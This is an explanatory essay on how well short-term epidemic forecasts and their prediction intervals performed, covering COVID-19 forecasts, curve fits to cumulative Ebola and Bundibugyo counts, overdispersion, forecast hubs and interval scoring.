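The same change in reporting can cause a jump in one database but not in another. In late April 2020 the United Kingdom began including care-home deaths in its count. Johns Hopkins University revised the whole history, while the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control changed only the latest figure, which left a jump in its series. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) give this example in *COVID-19 short-term forecasts*, the web page where the three Oxford economists published forecasts several times a week, using a method they designed to recover quickly from such breaks.

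### Forecasts designed to adapt

The economists identified four problems, because both the epidemic and the way officials measure it can change gradually or suddenly. They take the daily changes in the logarithm of the cumulative count, which are roughly percentage growth rates, and divide that series into short overlapping windows. Within each window, the software begins with a possible change of slope on every day and keeps only the changes that the data support. Averaging the results across windows gives a trend that can bend gradually or turn sharply.

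Extending such a flexible trend would produce wild forecasts, so Castle and colleagues use a cautious method called Cardt, which averages three simple time series models and had done well on data from the forecasting competitions. They apply it to the trend and, separately, to the trend's daily changes. The second version alone trends too strongly, so they average the two, which damps the growth.

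The economists also publish a second forecast, which is an average. They fit two versions of the trend model to data ending today and one, two and three days ago, average the eight resulting forecasts, and shift the averaged path so that it starts from the latest known total. Averaging makes the forecast less sensitive to one odd figure, like the 148 deaths on the last day of the Pakistani data, but slower to respond to a real change. When the two published forecasts differ considerably, the economists take it as a possible sign that something has just changed.

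The economists revised their intervals several times. The first intervals seemed far too wide, even though their nominal coverage was only 60%. The economists then calculated the margin of error in two ways, from the logarithms and from the raw totals, and used whichever was smaller, aiming for 80% coverage. Always choosing the smaller margin tends to make intervals too narrow. They told readers on their web page that they did not know how reliable the intervals were.

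Doornik, Castle and Hendry later checked the forecasts over longer periods in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* (2021). The table combines their results with those of the earlier paper. All the forecasts are for one week ahead, since the economists did not forecast as far as ten days. The intervals should contain the actual count 80% of the time.

| Forecasts | Outcomes below the interval | Outcomes above | Coverage |
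|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, several countries, to late April 2020 | | | 60% |
| Deaths, US states, May to July 2020 | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| Deaths, US states, August 2020 to January 2021 | 7% | 23% | 70% |
| Cases, US states, August 2020 to January 2021 | 8% | 27% | 66% |
| Deaths, six Latin American countries, May to December 2020 | 5% | 11% | 83% |
| Cases, six Latin American countries, May to December 2020 | 12% | 7% | 81% |

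Coverage in Latin America was close to the target. In the United States it fell in the later period, and about three-quarters of the misses were above the interval. If errors were roughly normal, the figures for deaths imply that outcomes were on average about 0.4 stated standard deviations above the forecasts and that errors were about 17% larger than stated. The forecasts were therefore too low and the intervals too narrow, as one would expect when a damped trend is used to forecast a growing wave.

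The point forecasts were more accurate than those from epidemiological models at Imperial College London. In spring 2020, Castle and colleagues compared 104 weekly death forecasts with Imperial's. In the first batch, covering weeks up to 4 April, their average error was 41% of the week's new deaths, against 75% for Imperial. By the last week of April, the gap had narrowed to 27% against 33%. Imperial's 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the actual number of deaths only 65% of the time.

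In Latin America, the economists' forecasts did better than those from Los Alamos National Laboratory partly because the economists had started allowing for the day of the week in July 2020. Los Alamos's forecasts for Brazil were too low when they started from a weekly low in reported deaths and too high when they started from a weekly high. This kind of bias is predictable, so a better model can remove it. One day ahead, Los Alamos's 80% intervals for deaths in the six countries contained only 57% of outcomes, compared with 91% for the economists' intervals.

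A forecasting method can adapt to a break in the series only after the break appears in the data. Doornik and colleagues expected their forecasts to run too high once growth slowed, and by 24 March 2020 some of the forecasts did. Adapting quickly can also cause errors. In June, Chile revised its case count without at first correcting the earlier figures, and the forecasts turned sharply upwards, as if cases had surged. Doornik and colleagues write that few measures of forecast uncertainty allow for unpredictable changes, and they doubt that anyone can forecast as far ahead as long-range models are claimed to.

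Even a forecaster who adapted perfectly on the day of a break could not change forecasts already published. If a new ten-day forecast came out every day, ten earlier forecasts would cover the day of the break. The break would affect all ten days of the most recent forecast and only the last day of the oldest.

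## Ebola in 2014 and 2026: curves fitted to cumulative totals

Many modellers fit a curve to cumulative totals as if each total were independent evidence. This avoidable error makes their intervals too narrow. *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated the problem using the West African Ebola epidemic. In its simulations, 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

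### How one miscount spreads

Suppose an outbreak has ten new cases a day, and on day 2 a clerk counts five patients twice.

| Day | True daily count | Reported daily count | True total | Reported total | Error in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 55 | 5 |

The clerk's mistake in one daily count makes four of the five cumulative totals wrong. Software that treats the errors in the totals as independent counts that mistake as four separate days of evidence for a higher curve.

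Random variation in one day's count also carries into every later total. If daily counts vary independently, the errors in the totals for days 4 and 5 have a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89, because both totals include the errors from the first four days. For days 24 and 25, the correlation is 0.98.

Suppose daily counts vary independently around a constant average, and someone estimates that average by fitting a straight line through zero to 25 days of cumulative totals. The estimate's standard deviation is only 9% larger than that of the plain average of the daily counts. But the standard error from ordinary least squares is about ten times too small. The factor is roughly 2√n for n days of data, so the overconfidence gets worse as data accumulate.

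### The simulation

King and colleagues used transmission models, which describe how people infect one another, rather than ARIMA or exponential smoothing. In their SEIR model, people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and finally removed. The model's main parameter is R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

An SEIR model can be stochastic, so that chance affects who gets infected, or deterministic, so that the same parameters always produce the same epidemic. Fitting a deterministic model means treating every gap between the curve and the data as measurement error.

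King and colleagues used a stochastic model to generate 500 artificial 39-week outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise. They then fitted a deterministic version of the model to the weekly new cases and, separately, to the cumulative totals.

Both fits gave roughly the right R₀ on average, since early in an outbreak R₀ determines how fast either curve grows. But the fits to cumulative data gave far narrower confidence intervals and greatly underestimated the measurement noise, because adding up the counts had smoothed it away. Their 99% intervals contained the true R₀ only 25% of the time. If the estimates of R₀ were unbiased and roughly normal, those intervals should have been about eight times as wide. The paper shows the coverage for weekly counts only in a chart.

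These were confidence intervals for a parameter, so the 25% is not an estimate of how often forecasts of Ebola totals failed. Forecasts from such a model still have the same problem, because they start from an R₀ that looks too certain and add too little measurement noise. A deterministic model also leaves out chance in transmission, so its intervals widen too slowly as the horizon gets longer.

### A stochastic model for Ebola

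King and colleagues instead fitted the stochastic model to weekly new cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, using data from a World Health Organization report of 1 October 2014. The confidence intervals for R₀ were somewhat wider than those from cumulative data, and the forecasts were much more uncertain. For Sierra Leone, the forecast range kept widening as the horizon lengthened.

A wider range is more believable here, but King and colleagues compared only the widths of the two forecasts' ranges, not how often later counts fell inside them. Their checks suggest that the stochastic model was wrong in places. In Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole, each week's cases resembled the previous week's more closely than in nearly all of 500 simulations. The model passed that test for Sierra Leone but did less well on harder ones. Some of the extra width may therefore come from noise that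 the fitting procedure added to compensate for a poor model of the epidemic. King and colleagues acknowledge that noise can do this, and they do not claim that the SEIR model was good enough for accurate forecasts.

### Why ARIMA avoids this fault

An ARIMA(0,2,1) model also starts from cumulative totals, but it differences them twice and assumes only that the innovations are independent. In the five-day example, the clerk's mistake raises one change in the daily count by five and lowers the next by five, but doesn't affect later changes. The forecast still starts from the reported total of 55, which is correct if officials never remove the duplicates, because future official totals will contain them too.

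The model has other weaknesses, as the deaths forecast for Pakistan showed, but its intervals do allow for errors that accumulate from day to day.

Growth curves fitted directly to totals, like those for Hubei, have the same fault, and so do ordinary regressions. *Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak* fits three regressions to a running annual total of US measles cases, alongside ARIMA models. The regressions include a permanent step in 2014, 2019 and 2025, because cases from a large outbreak stay in every later total. These steps account for three known outbreaks, but an unusually high or low count in any other year also stays in every later total, and the regressions have no term for it.

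### Forecasts and scenarios for the 2026 outbreak

Bundibugyo virus disease is a form of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak on 15 May 2026 and had 11,645 confirmed cases by 17 November. Modellers published a great deal about the outbreak, but few short-term forecasts that anyone could score.

*Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, reviews the work up to 17 June. Most of it estimated how many infections had already occurred or where travellers might carry the virus. One group, epiforecasts, gave a 90% interval of 2,321 to 8,011 for infections up to 13 June, when laboratories had confirmed 782 cases. That interval is for the current number of infections, which nobody can count, rather than for a future official total.

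The same group's *BVDOutbreakSize* (epiforecasts, 2026) fits suspected cases, confirmed cases, deaths and cases exported to Uganda together, and forecasts each series one week ahead. The group archives its results with every release, so others could check the intervals against later reports. Nobody appears to have published such a check, or to have scored a ten-day interval for the outbreak's total.

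The best-known projections were conditional scenarios. CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) gives a 65% chance of more than 20,000 cases within three months if only 20% of patients are isolated and nothing else is done, and a 5% chance of reaching 10,000 if 70% are isolated. ECDC thought the projections might be too high, partly because the median R₀ in the model was 2.51, compared with an estimate of 1.37 from an earlier outbreak of the same virus.

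About eleven weeks later, the country had 5,514 confirmed cases. That does not refute the 65%, because more than 20% of patients may have been isolated and many infections go unconfirmed. If the June ratio of infections to confirmed cases still held, the true number of infections would have been between 16,500 and 56,000. To turn the scenarios into a forecast, CDC would have had to say how likely each level of isolation was.

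A crowd forecast came closer to a ten-day horizon, but no interval was published. Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), part of a tournament dated 18 May, collected forecasts of the total that the Africa CDC would report by 31 May. The community forecast was 187 deaths, and the answer was 301.

### Eleven days ahead

The nearest horizon with a published check is eleven days. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, fitted curves to 21 of the country's cumulative totals between 14 May and 14 July. The best fit was a Gompertz curve, which climbs towards a ceiling K:

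$$C(t) = K e^{-b e^{-rt}}$$

The total's daily percentage growth on this curve is rb·e^(−rt), which halves about every 20 days with the fitted r of 0.034.

To test the curve, Mwenebitu and colleagues refitted it to data ending on four earlier dates and forecast the total for 14 July. The actual total was 2,073. The earliest forecast, made 22 days ahead, was 27% too low. The table shows the other three beside straight-line forecasts, calculated from the paper's totals, which assume that the most recent average daily increase continues.

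| Forecast origin | Days ahead | Total at origin | Gompertz forecast | Straight-line forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 17 | 1,274 | 1,620 | 1,937 | 2,073 |
| 3 July | 11 | 1,528 | 1,820 | 1,994 | 2,073 |
| 8 July | 6 | 1,792 | 1,956 | 2,109 | 2,073 |

The eleven-day Gompertz forecast was 12% below the actual cumulative total, but 46% too low on new cases, since it implied 292 and there were 545. The straight line was more accurate from all three forecast origins. An ARIMA(0,2,1) forecast is also a straight line, although its slope would depend on θ.

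One reason for the difference is that a curve fitted to all the totals does not have to pass through the latest one. Even when fitted to data up to 14 July, the Gompertz curve gave 2,024 for that day, 49 cases below the total officials had just reported. A straight-line or ARIMA forecast starts from the reported total.

Mwenebitu and colleagues gave no interval for the eleven-day forecast. Their final fit had a root mean square error of 34 cases. An interval based on that error alone would extend 67 cases either side of the forecast, but the forecast missed by 253.

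All four forecasts were too low, but they predicted the same target from overlapping data, so they amount to little more than one test. Mwenebitu and colleagues rightly say that these errors do not establish a general pattern of underprediction.

### A range that failed within six weeks

Mwenebitu and colleagues also extended the Gompertz curve from 14 July 2026 to 14 January 2027 and gave a 95% range of 3,049 to 4,110 cases for the later date. The total passed the upper limit within 39 days. *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists, gives 5,514 confirmed cases by 22 August.

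The one-month range almost certainly failed too. Every fitted Gompertz curve rises, so the upper limit for 14 August must be below the January limit of 4,110. Interpolating between the totals for 14 July and 22 August gives roughly 4,500 to 4,800 cases by 14 August.

The curve failed because the growth rate stopped falling. The fitted curve's growth rate fell from 1.9% a day on 14 July to 0.5% a day on 22 August. The reported total grew by about 2.5% a day in the last few days of the data, and it averaged the same rate from then until 22 August. Even the paper's highest scenario, a constant 47.6 new cases a day, gave only about 3,930 cases by that date.

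The way Mwenebitu and colleagues calculated the range also made it narrow. They shuffled the differences between the totals and the fitted curve, refitted the curve to each shuffled series 2,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results. Shuffling treats the errors as independent, the assumption King and colleagues had criticised. The method also assumes that the Gompertz shape is correct, so the range describes where the fitted curve might lie, not where the official count might go.

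Mwenebitu and colleagues call these projections "conditional planning scenarios" and warn against using them as upper bounds. CDC's scenarios depended on particular public health measures, whereas this one assumed that growth would keep slowing as the curve described. A forecaster using the same curve would have made the same assumption.

### Overdispersion

Case counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution assumed for Hubei allows, because infections come in clusters and officials report them in batches. This extra variation is called overdispersion. A common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, in which a count with mean μ has variance

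$$\mu + k\mu^2$$

where k sets the amount of extra variation. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 cases a day for ten days, or 1,000 in total, and k is 0.1:

| Assumption | Standard deviation of ten-day total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 32 | 938 to 1,062 |
| Negative binomial, days independent | 105 | 794 to 1,206 |
| Negative binomial, extra variation shared by all ten days | 318 | 377 to 1,623 |

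If the second row's assumptions were correct, the Poisson interval would cover about 45% of outcomes. If the third row's were correct, the Poisson interval would cover about 15% and the second row's interval only 48%. Allowing for overdispersion improves coverage a lot, but for a ten-day total it matters just as much whether the extra variation cancels out across days.

In November 2026, Cedar News' *Accounting for Overdispersion Improves Prediction Interval Coverage in Early Outbreak Models* described a comparison of ordinary least squares, Poisson and negative binomial models, each with an exponential and a Gompertz curve. The headline result is plausible, but the article doesn't name the study or give any coverage figures, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

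*Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* simulates 1,000 outbreaks in each of four scenarios. It checks several models' confidence intervals for that number, meaning how many people each case is currently infecting, using 7 and 14 days of data. As the title indicates, the Poisson intervals are too narrow when counts are overdispersed. If the variance is φ times the mean, a Poisson standard error is too small by a factor of √φ, so with φ = 4 the interval should be twice as wide.

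Ganyani (2019) found that overdispersion can make it hard to identify how an outbreak is growing early on, even when the model allows for overdispersion, as a negative binomial model does. An extra dispersion parameter also does not correct a model fitted to cumulative totals, because it changes only the assumed variance of each total and does not account for the correlation between totals. This applies to two of the three measles regressions, which have such a parameter.

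The clearest coverage figures come from routine disease surveillance in Japan. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) forecasts cases by prefecture one week ahead. Its 95% intervals for these small local counts contained about 98% of outcomes. When the model added the prefectures together as if their errors were independent, the intervals for the national count covered much less:

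| Disease | Coverage of 95% intervals for the national count |
|---|---|
| Syphilis | 83% |
| Enterohaemorrhagic *E. coli* | 86% |
| Legionellosis | 81% |
| Amebiasis | 92% |

Holidays, when reporting falls everywhere at once, explain some but not all of the shortfall. For syphilis, the interval covered only 41% of the 63 weeks that included New Year, Golden Week or Obon, compared with 87% of other weeks. A model could allow for holidays in advance because their dates are known.

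Widening the national intervals by a factor estimated from earlier forecast errors raised coverage to between 92% and 96%. Forecasters could make this correction without identifying every cause of the shared errors, but they needed a long record of past forecasts, which isn't available in the first weeks of a new outbreak.

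## The COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs: coverage checked on many forecasts

A forecast hub is a public archive in which many teams forecast the same targets in the same format, before anyone knows the outcomes. Hubs provide a long, dated record that anyone can score, which most of the forecasts discussed so far lack. In the US record, 95% intervals for COVID-19 cases one week ahead contained about nine in ten outcomes overall, but fewer than half in November 2020, as the winter wave began. Intervals for deaths were much more reliable.

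### How a hub works

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020. Every Monday, teams sent in forecasts for the states and the country, using whatever methods and data they chose. Each forecast was a list of quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For example, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the limits of a 95% interval. The hub asked for 23 quantiles for deaths, which give a median and 11 intervals from 10% to 98%. It asked for seven quantiles for cases, which teams also forecast for more than 3,000 counties.

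The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC published. At first the ensemble averaged each quantile across the models, but from late July 2020 it took the median. If five teams put the upper limit for a state at 1,200, 1,300, 1,350, 1,400 and 9,000 cases, the average is 2,850 and the median is 1,350. Taking the median limits the effect of one extreme forecast, but the ensemble's interval is still too narrow if most of the teams are overconfident.

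Recruiting more teams seems to improve an ensemble forecast more than choosing among them. Funk (2026) found that larger ensembles in the European COVID-19 hub were more accurate and more stable, while picking the models with the best records gave no particular advantage.

### Weekly counts and cumulative totals

The US hub originally collected forecasts of cumulative deaths. Its later forecasts of cases and deaths were for weekly counts, and its forecasts of hospital admissions were for daily counts. The German and Polish hub collected both weekly and cumulative forecasts. Teams submitted early in the week and the target weeks ended on Saturday, so "one week ahead" meant about five days and "two weeks ahead" meant about twelve. The two-week forecasts are therefore the closest match to a ten-day forecast.

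For the first target week, weekly and cumulative forecasts are equivalent because they differ only by the last known total. After that, the cumulative total also includes errors from earlier weeks. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 100 deaths in week one and 200 in week two. The error in the two-week total then has a standard deviation of 224 if the weekly errors are independent, but 300 if they are perfectly correlated. Adding the weekly upper limits gives the correct upper limit for the total only if the errors are perfectly correlated. Weekly quantiles don't show how the errors are related, which is why the German and Polish hub asked for both kinds of forecast.

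Prediction intervals for weekly counts and cumulative totals had similar coverage at twelve days ahead. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) evaluated ten weeks of forecasts from October to December 2020. Adding up its results for cases and deaths in the two countries shows that the median ensemble's 95% intervals contained 29 of 36 weekly counts and 28 of 36 cumulative totals.

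Results for weekly counts are a less reliable guide to cumulative counts further ahead. A forecast that misses a short surge in week two may still get the weekly count for week four right, but its cumulative total for week four will be too low by the number of cases it missed.

### Case forecasts in three waves

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021. The forecasts were of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. About 97% were for counties, and only 5,136 were for the whole country. To qualify, a team had to submit complete quantiles for most places and at least half of the weeks, which excluded about a third of the 15 million forecasts submitted.

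Nearly every team was overconfident. Only one model's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels, and the lowest coverage was 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any level.

Coverage also fell at longer horizons. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), some of whom led the hub, reported the ensemble's record up to September 2021 in a blog post. One week ahead, its 95% intervals contained 89% to 92% of outcomes, whether for cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Coverage for cases was below 80% at three and four weeks, but coverage for deaths was still 88% at four weeks.

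Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into four phases, using estimates of how many people each case was infecting. A week counted as increasing if that number was above 1 with at least 90% probability, and as decreasing if it was below 1 with the same probability. The weeks in between were peaks or low points. Coverage was highest at the low points for nearly every team. Coverage dropped below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In the last set of ensemble forecasts that the CDC published, in December 2021, the outcome fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

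Teams generally forecast too few cases while the epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking, the same kind of bias that followed the break in Hubei. In many of the worst periods, they correctly predicted the direction of change but not its speed. Forecasts of a clear increase were most common at the peak, when growth was about to end. In the growing and shrinking phases, most teams did worse than a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count, but only because the baseline's intervals were wider.

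One model, LNQ-ens1, came close to 95% coverage in all four phases. It combined three machine learning models, using weights that its team chose by hand each week. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the model was not tested in the Delta and Omicron waves.

In September 2021, the hub dropped case forecasts beyond one week from its official ensemble. Reich and colleagues explain that they had informally decided a forecast was reliable enough to publish if coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Most of the longer-range case forecasts failed this very lenient standard.

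### Death forecasts

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because teams can use reported cases as a warning, which the Pakistani model did not do.

The hub's early death forecasts are the largest published check on a cumulative target at close to ten days. Ray, Wattanachit and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Forecasts of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the U.S*, scored 2,512 ensemble forecasts of cumulative deaths for weeks ending between 23 May and 25 July 2020:

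| Days ahead | Coverage of original 95% intervals | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| 12 | 87.0% | 93.2% |
| 19 | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| 26 | 90.1% | 92.8% |

Rounding the interval limits changed whether 120 forecasts counted as hits or misses, and 99 of those were for weeks with no new deaths. The ensemble averaged the teams' limits, so its lower limit was rarely a whole number. If a territory has had 12 deaths and the interval for next week's total starts at 12.3, a week with no new deaths counts as a miss. Rounding the limit down to 12 makes it a hit.

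Rounding is reasonable because deaths are whole numbers, but it improves coverage mostly in places with few deaths. For a country with thousands of deaths, rounding would hardly matter, and the original 87% may be the better guide. Ray and colleagues also report that 1.4% of outcomes exceeded the 99% quantile, close to the expected 1%, so the upper tail was not badly wrong.

Coverage for weekly deaths was also fairly good in later forecasts. Reich and colleagues found no sustained period in which it fell below 50%, but they did find such periods for cases and hospital admissions.

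### Counting hits

An overall coverage rate can hide a failure in every wave. Suppose a forecaster publishes intervals for 50 states over 73 weeks. In 67 quiet weeks they contain 99% of outcomes, and in the other six, the two weeks when each of three waves takes off, they contain 50%. The average is

$$\frac{67 \times 0.99 + 6 \times 0.50}{73} \approx 95\%$$

Prediction intervals can have perfect coverage overall yet fail half the time in the weeks when hospitals most need them. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, which tests a method on US COVID-19 data, reports that nominal and empirical coverage roughly match across all states, dates and horizons. That is a good result, but a match over all dates combined doesn't show whether the intervals held when cases were rising.

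A better check counts hits separately by horizon, place and phase. The phase should depend on what forecasters could see at the forecast origin, such as whether cases had risen over the previous two weeks. A growth phase defined with hindsight tends to include the weeks when cases exceeded expectations, which makes coverage look too low even for perfect forecasts. With perfect 95% intervals, 2.5% of outcomes fall above the upper limit. The intervals would therefore cover only 90% of the quarter of outcomes that were highest relative to the forecast, and only 50% of the highest twentieth. Lopez and colleagues used estimates that drew partly on later data, so hindsight may explain some of the drop they found, though probably not most of it.

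Forecasts for neighbouring places are not separate tests either, because a national wave can push dozens of states above their intervals in the same week. If hits in n places have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Ten weeks of such forecasts would look like 500 tests but be worth about 32, even if the weeks were independent. The standard error of a 95% coverage rate would then be 3.9 percentage points instead of 1.0, and an observed coverage of 88% could plausibly be bad luck.

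A single week of low coverage is therefore weak evidence of a bad model. Reich and colleagues make this point, and cite failures over several weeks in a row and in more than one wave as evidence that the hub's case forecasts were miscalibrated.

Successive forecasts also overlap. Twelve-day forecasts that start a week apart share five days, and if both are for cumulative totals, a surge in those days affects both. The simplest remedy is to score only every second forecast, so that none overlap, as in the 12 rounds of global forecasts. Another is to keep all the forecasts but estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole blocks of weeks, keeping all the states together in each block.

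### Which version of the data counts

Officials correct their figures for months, so an evaluator has to choose which version to score forecasts against. Ray and colleagues downloaded the outcomes on 26 July 2020, one day after the last target date, so the final week's totals had barely been corrected, while those for May had been corrected for two months. Lopez and colleagues used the figures as they stood in April 2022. In their data, 17% of the weekly state counts included at least one revised day, but leaving those weeks out hardly changed their comparison of the models.

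Revisions affect cumulative and weekly targets differently. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Moving those cases back to the weeks they belong to removes the jump from the weekly count, but the cumulative total after 24 November is still 22,000 higher. Any forecast of that total made before 24 November will be too low by that amount unless the forecaster anticipated the correction. Only two teams, both based in Poland, explicitly allowed for the added cases.

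Which version of the count to score against depends on what the interval was meant to predict. If it was for the total that a ministry would announce on 4 July, the figure announced that day is the fair test. If it was for how many people had tested positive by 4 July, the corrected figure is better. Evaluators should choose before they look at the results, and scoring against both versions shows whether the choice matters. Bracher and colleagues registered their evaluation plan before the German and Polish forecasts began. They repeated the analysis with a second source of data and got similar overall results.

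### Scoring width as well as hits

The interval score, where lower is better, counts both width and misses. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, which gives the 40-point penalty mentioned earlier. For a 50% interval, the penalty is only 4 points, because about half of the outcomes should fall outside it.

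Suppose two forecasters predict a cumulative total, and the outcome is 10,320 deaths:

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10,100 | 10,500 |
| 50% interval | 10,030 to 10,170 | 10,160 to 10,840 |
| 95% interval | 9,900 to 10,300 | 9,500 to 11,500 |
| Error of median | 220 | 180 |
| Score of 50% interval | 740 | 680 |
| Score of 95% interval | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Weighted interval score | 130 | 124 |

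The narrow 95% interval misses the outcome by 20 deaths and scores 400 + 40 × 20 = 1,200. The wide interval contains the outcome but scores 2,000 because of its width. Lower scores are better, so the narrow interval does better here, as it would with any miss of fewer than 40 deaths. If it missed by 60, it would score 2,800 and do worse than the wide one.

The last row combines the median and both intervals. With K intervals and a median m, the weighted interval score (WIS) is

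$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The narrow forecast's WIS is (110 + 0.25 × 740 + 0.025 × 1,200) ÷ 2.5 = 130. The wide forecast scores slightly better, at 124, because its median and 50% interval were better. Bracher and colleagues explain in their paper on scoring that the WIS is in the same units as the target and equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number.

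Each death by which the outcome falls outside an interval adds one point to the weighted sum, whatever the interval's level, because the weight α/2 cancels the penalty factor 2/α. But the width of a 95% interval counts a tenth as much as the width of a 50% interval. A good WIS therefore depends mostly on the middle of the forecast, so anyone who plans around the 95% limits should check their coverage separately.

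Places with more cases also have larger scores, so evaluators usually divide a model's WIS by that of the no-change baseline. By this measure, Reich and colleagues found that the ensemble's death forecasts improved on the baseline by 33% one week ahead and 47% four weeks ahead. The ensemble's advantage in forecasting cases shrank at longer horizons.

### Time series models against mechanistic models

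Mechanistic models represent how infections spread. Many use the renewal equation:

$$E[I_t] = R_t \sum_{j} w_j\, I_{t-j}$$

The expected number of new infections today is the reproduction number R times a weighted sum of earlier daily infections, where the weight for infections j days ago is how infectious people are j days after catching the disease. ARIMA and exponential smoothing use only the pattern of past counts.

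*A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues, 2023) tested mechanistic and statistical models on daily cases in six large US states from March 2020 to March 2021. The mechanistic models were EpiEstim and EpiNow2, both based on the renewal equation. The statistical models were a seasonal ARIMA, a Gaussian process and Prophet, a trend-fitting program. Each Sunday, the models used about two months of data to forecast the next two weeks.

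On average, the statistical models were at least as accurate as the mechanistic ones, and they captured volatility better. They also avoided several faults of the ARIMA forecasts for Pakistan. The seasonal ARIMA used the logarithm of daily cases and compared each day with the same day a week earlier, and its Bayesian fitting allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. EpiEstim was handicapped by its Poisson distribution for daily counts and by projecting recent estimates of R forward, which meant its intervals did not allow for transmission to speed up or slow down.

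However, the comparison was retrospective and used corrected data that were not available at the time. Banholzer and colleagues also tried several versions of each model and chose the best-scoring ones using the same forecasts on which they then compared the models, which probably makes all the models look better than they are.

The German and Polish hub tested its models in real time. It included an exponential smoothing model with multiplicative errors, like the one Petropoulos and Makridakis used, alongside EpiNow2. The table adds up the coverage of 95% intervals for cumulative cases and deaths twelve days ahead, and gives the average WIS for cases:

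| Forecast | Outcomes inside 95% interval | WIS, German cases | WIS, Polish cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 33 of 36 | 39,244 | 52,303 |
| Median ensemble | 28 of 36 | 34,461 | 30,699 |
| EpiNow2 | 25 of 36 | 34,253 | 30,303 |
| No-change baseline | 22 of 36 | 37,155 | 53,656 |

Exponential smoothing had the best coverage of the four, at 92%, but a worse WIS than EpiNow2 and the ensemble in both countries. The same was true for deaths. Its point forecasts were often far off, and its intervals were wide, but not too wide. Its 50% intervals contained 16 of 36 outcomes, whereas those for the world total in early 2020 had contained 11 of 12. The same kind of model can evidently be too cautious in one setting and about right in another.

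These figures come from nine overlapping forecasts of four related series, so the gap between 33 and 25 hits is at most weak evidence of a real difference. Bracher and colleagues found no clear sign that any type of model did better than the others. Forecasts by human judgement did relatively well just after a change in trend, perhaps because people knew about new restrictions before their effects appeared in the data.

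*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic ones at forecasting influenza-like illness. It finds no consistent difference between them in the more recent seasons, when the target was hospital admissions.

### Influenza and other respiratory infections since the pandemic

FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, has run nearly every season since 2013–14 and now collects forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals fell from 90% one week ahead to 84% four weeks ahead in 2021–22, and from 86% to 78% in 2022–23. From October 2022 to January 2023, when admissions rose quickly and then peaked, the only model with coverage above 80% relied on human judgement.

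The ensemble had similar problems in the latest season. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), it ranked 7th of 39 models and was one of 12 that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. But its 50% and 95% intervals did not capture the increase in admissions in late December 2025 or the decrease in mid-January 2026. Admissions peaked between the two, in the week ending 27 December.

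Germany's results for 2024–25 were better. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) evaluates up to eight models that forecast visits to general practitioners and hospital admissions for acute respiratory infections. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. Officials later revised all of these figures, so the teams first estimated what the latest incomplete counts would become (a nowcast) and forecast from there. A forecaster who treats incomplete counts as final will tend to start too low and may mistake the missing reports for a decline.

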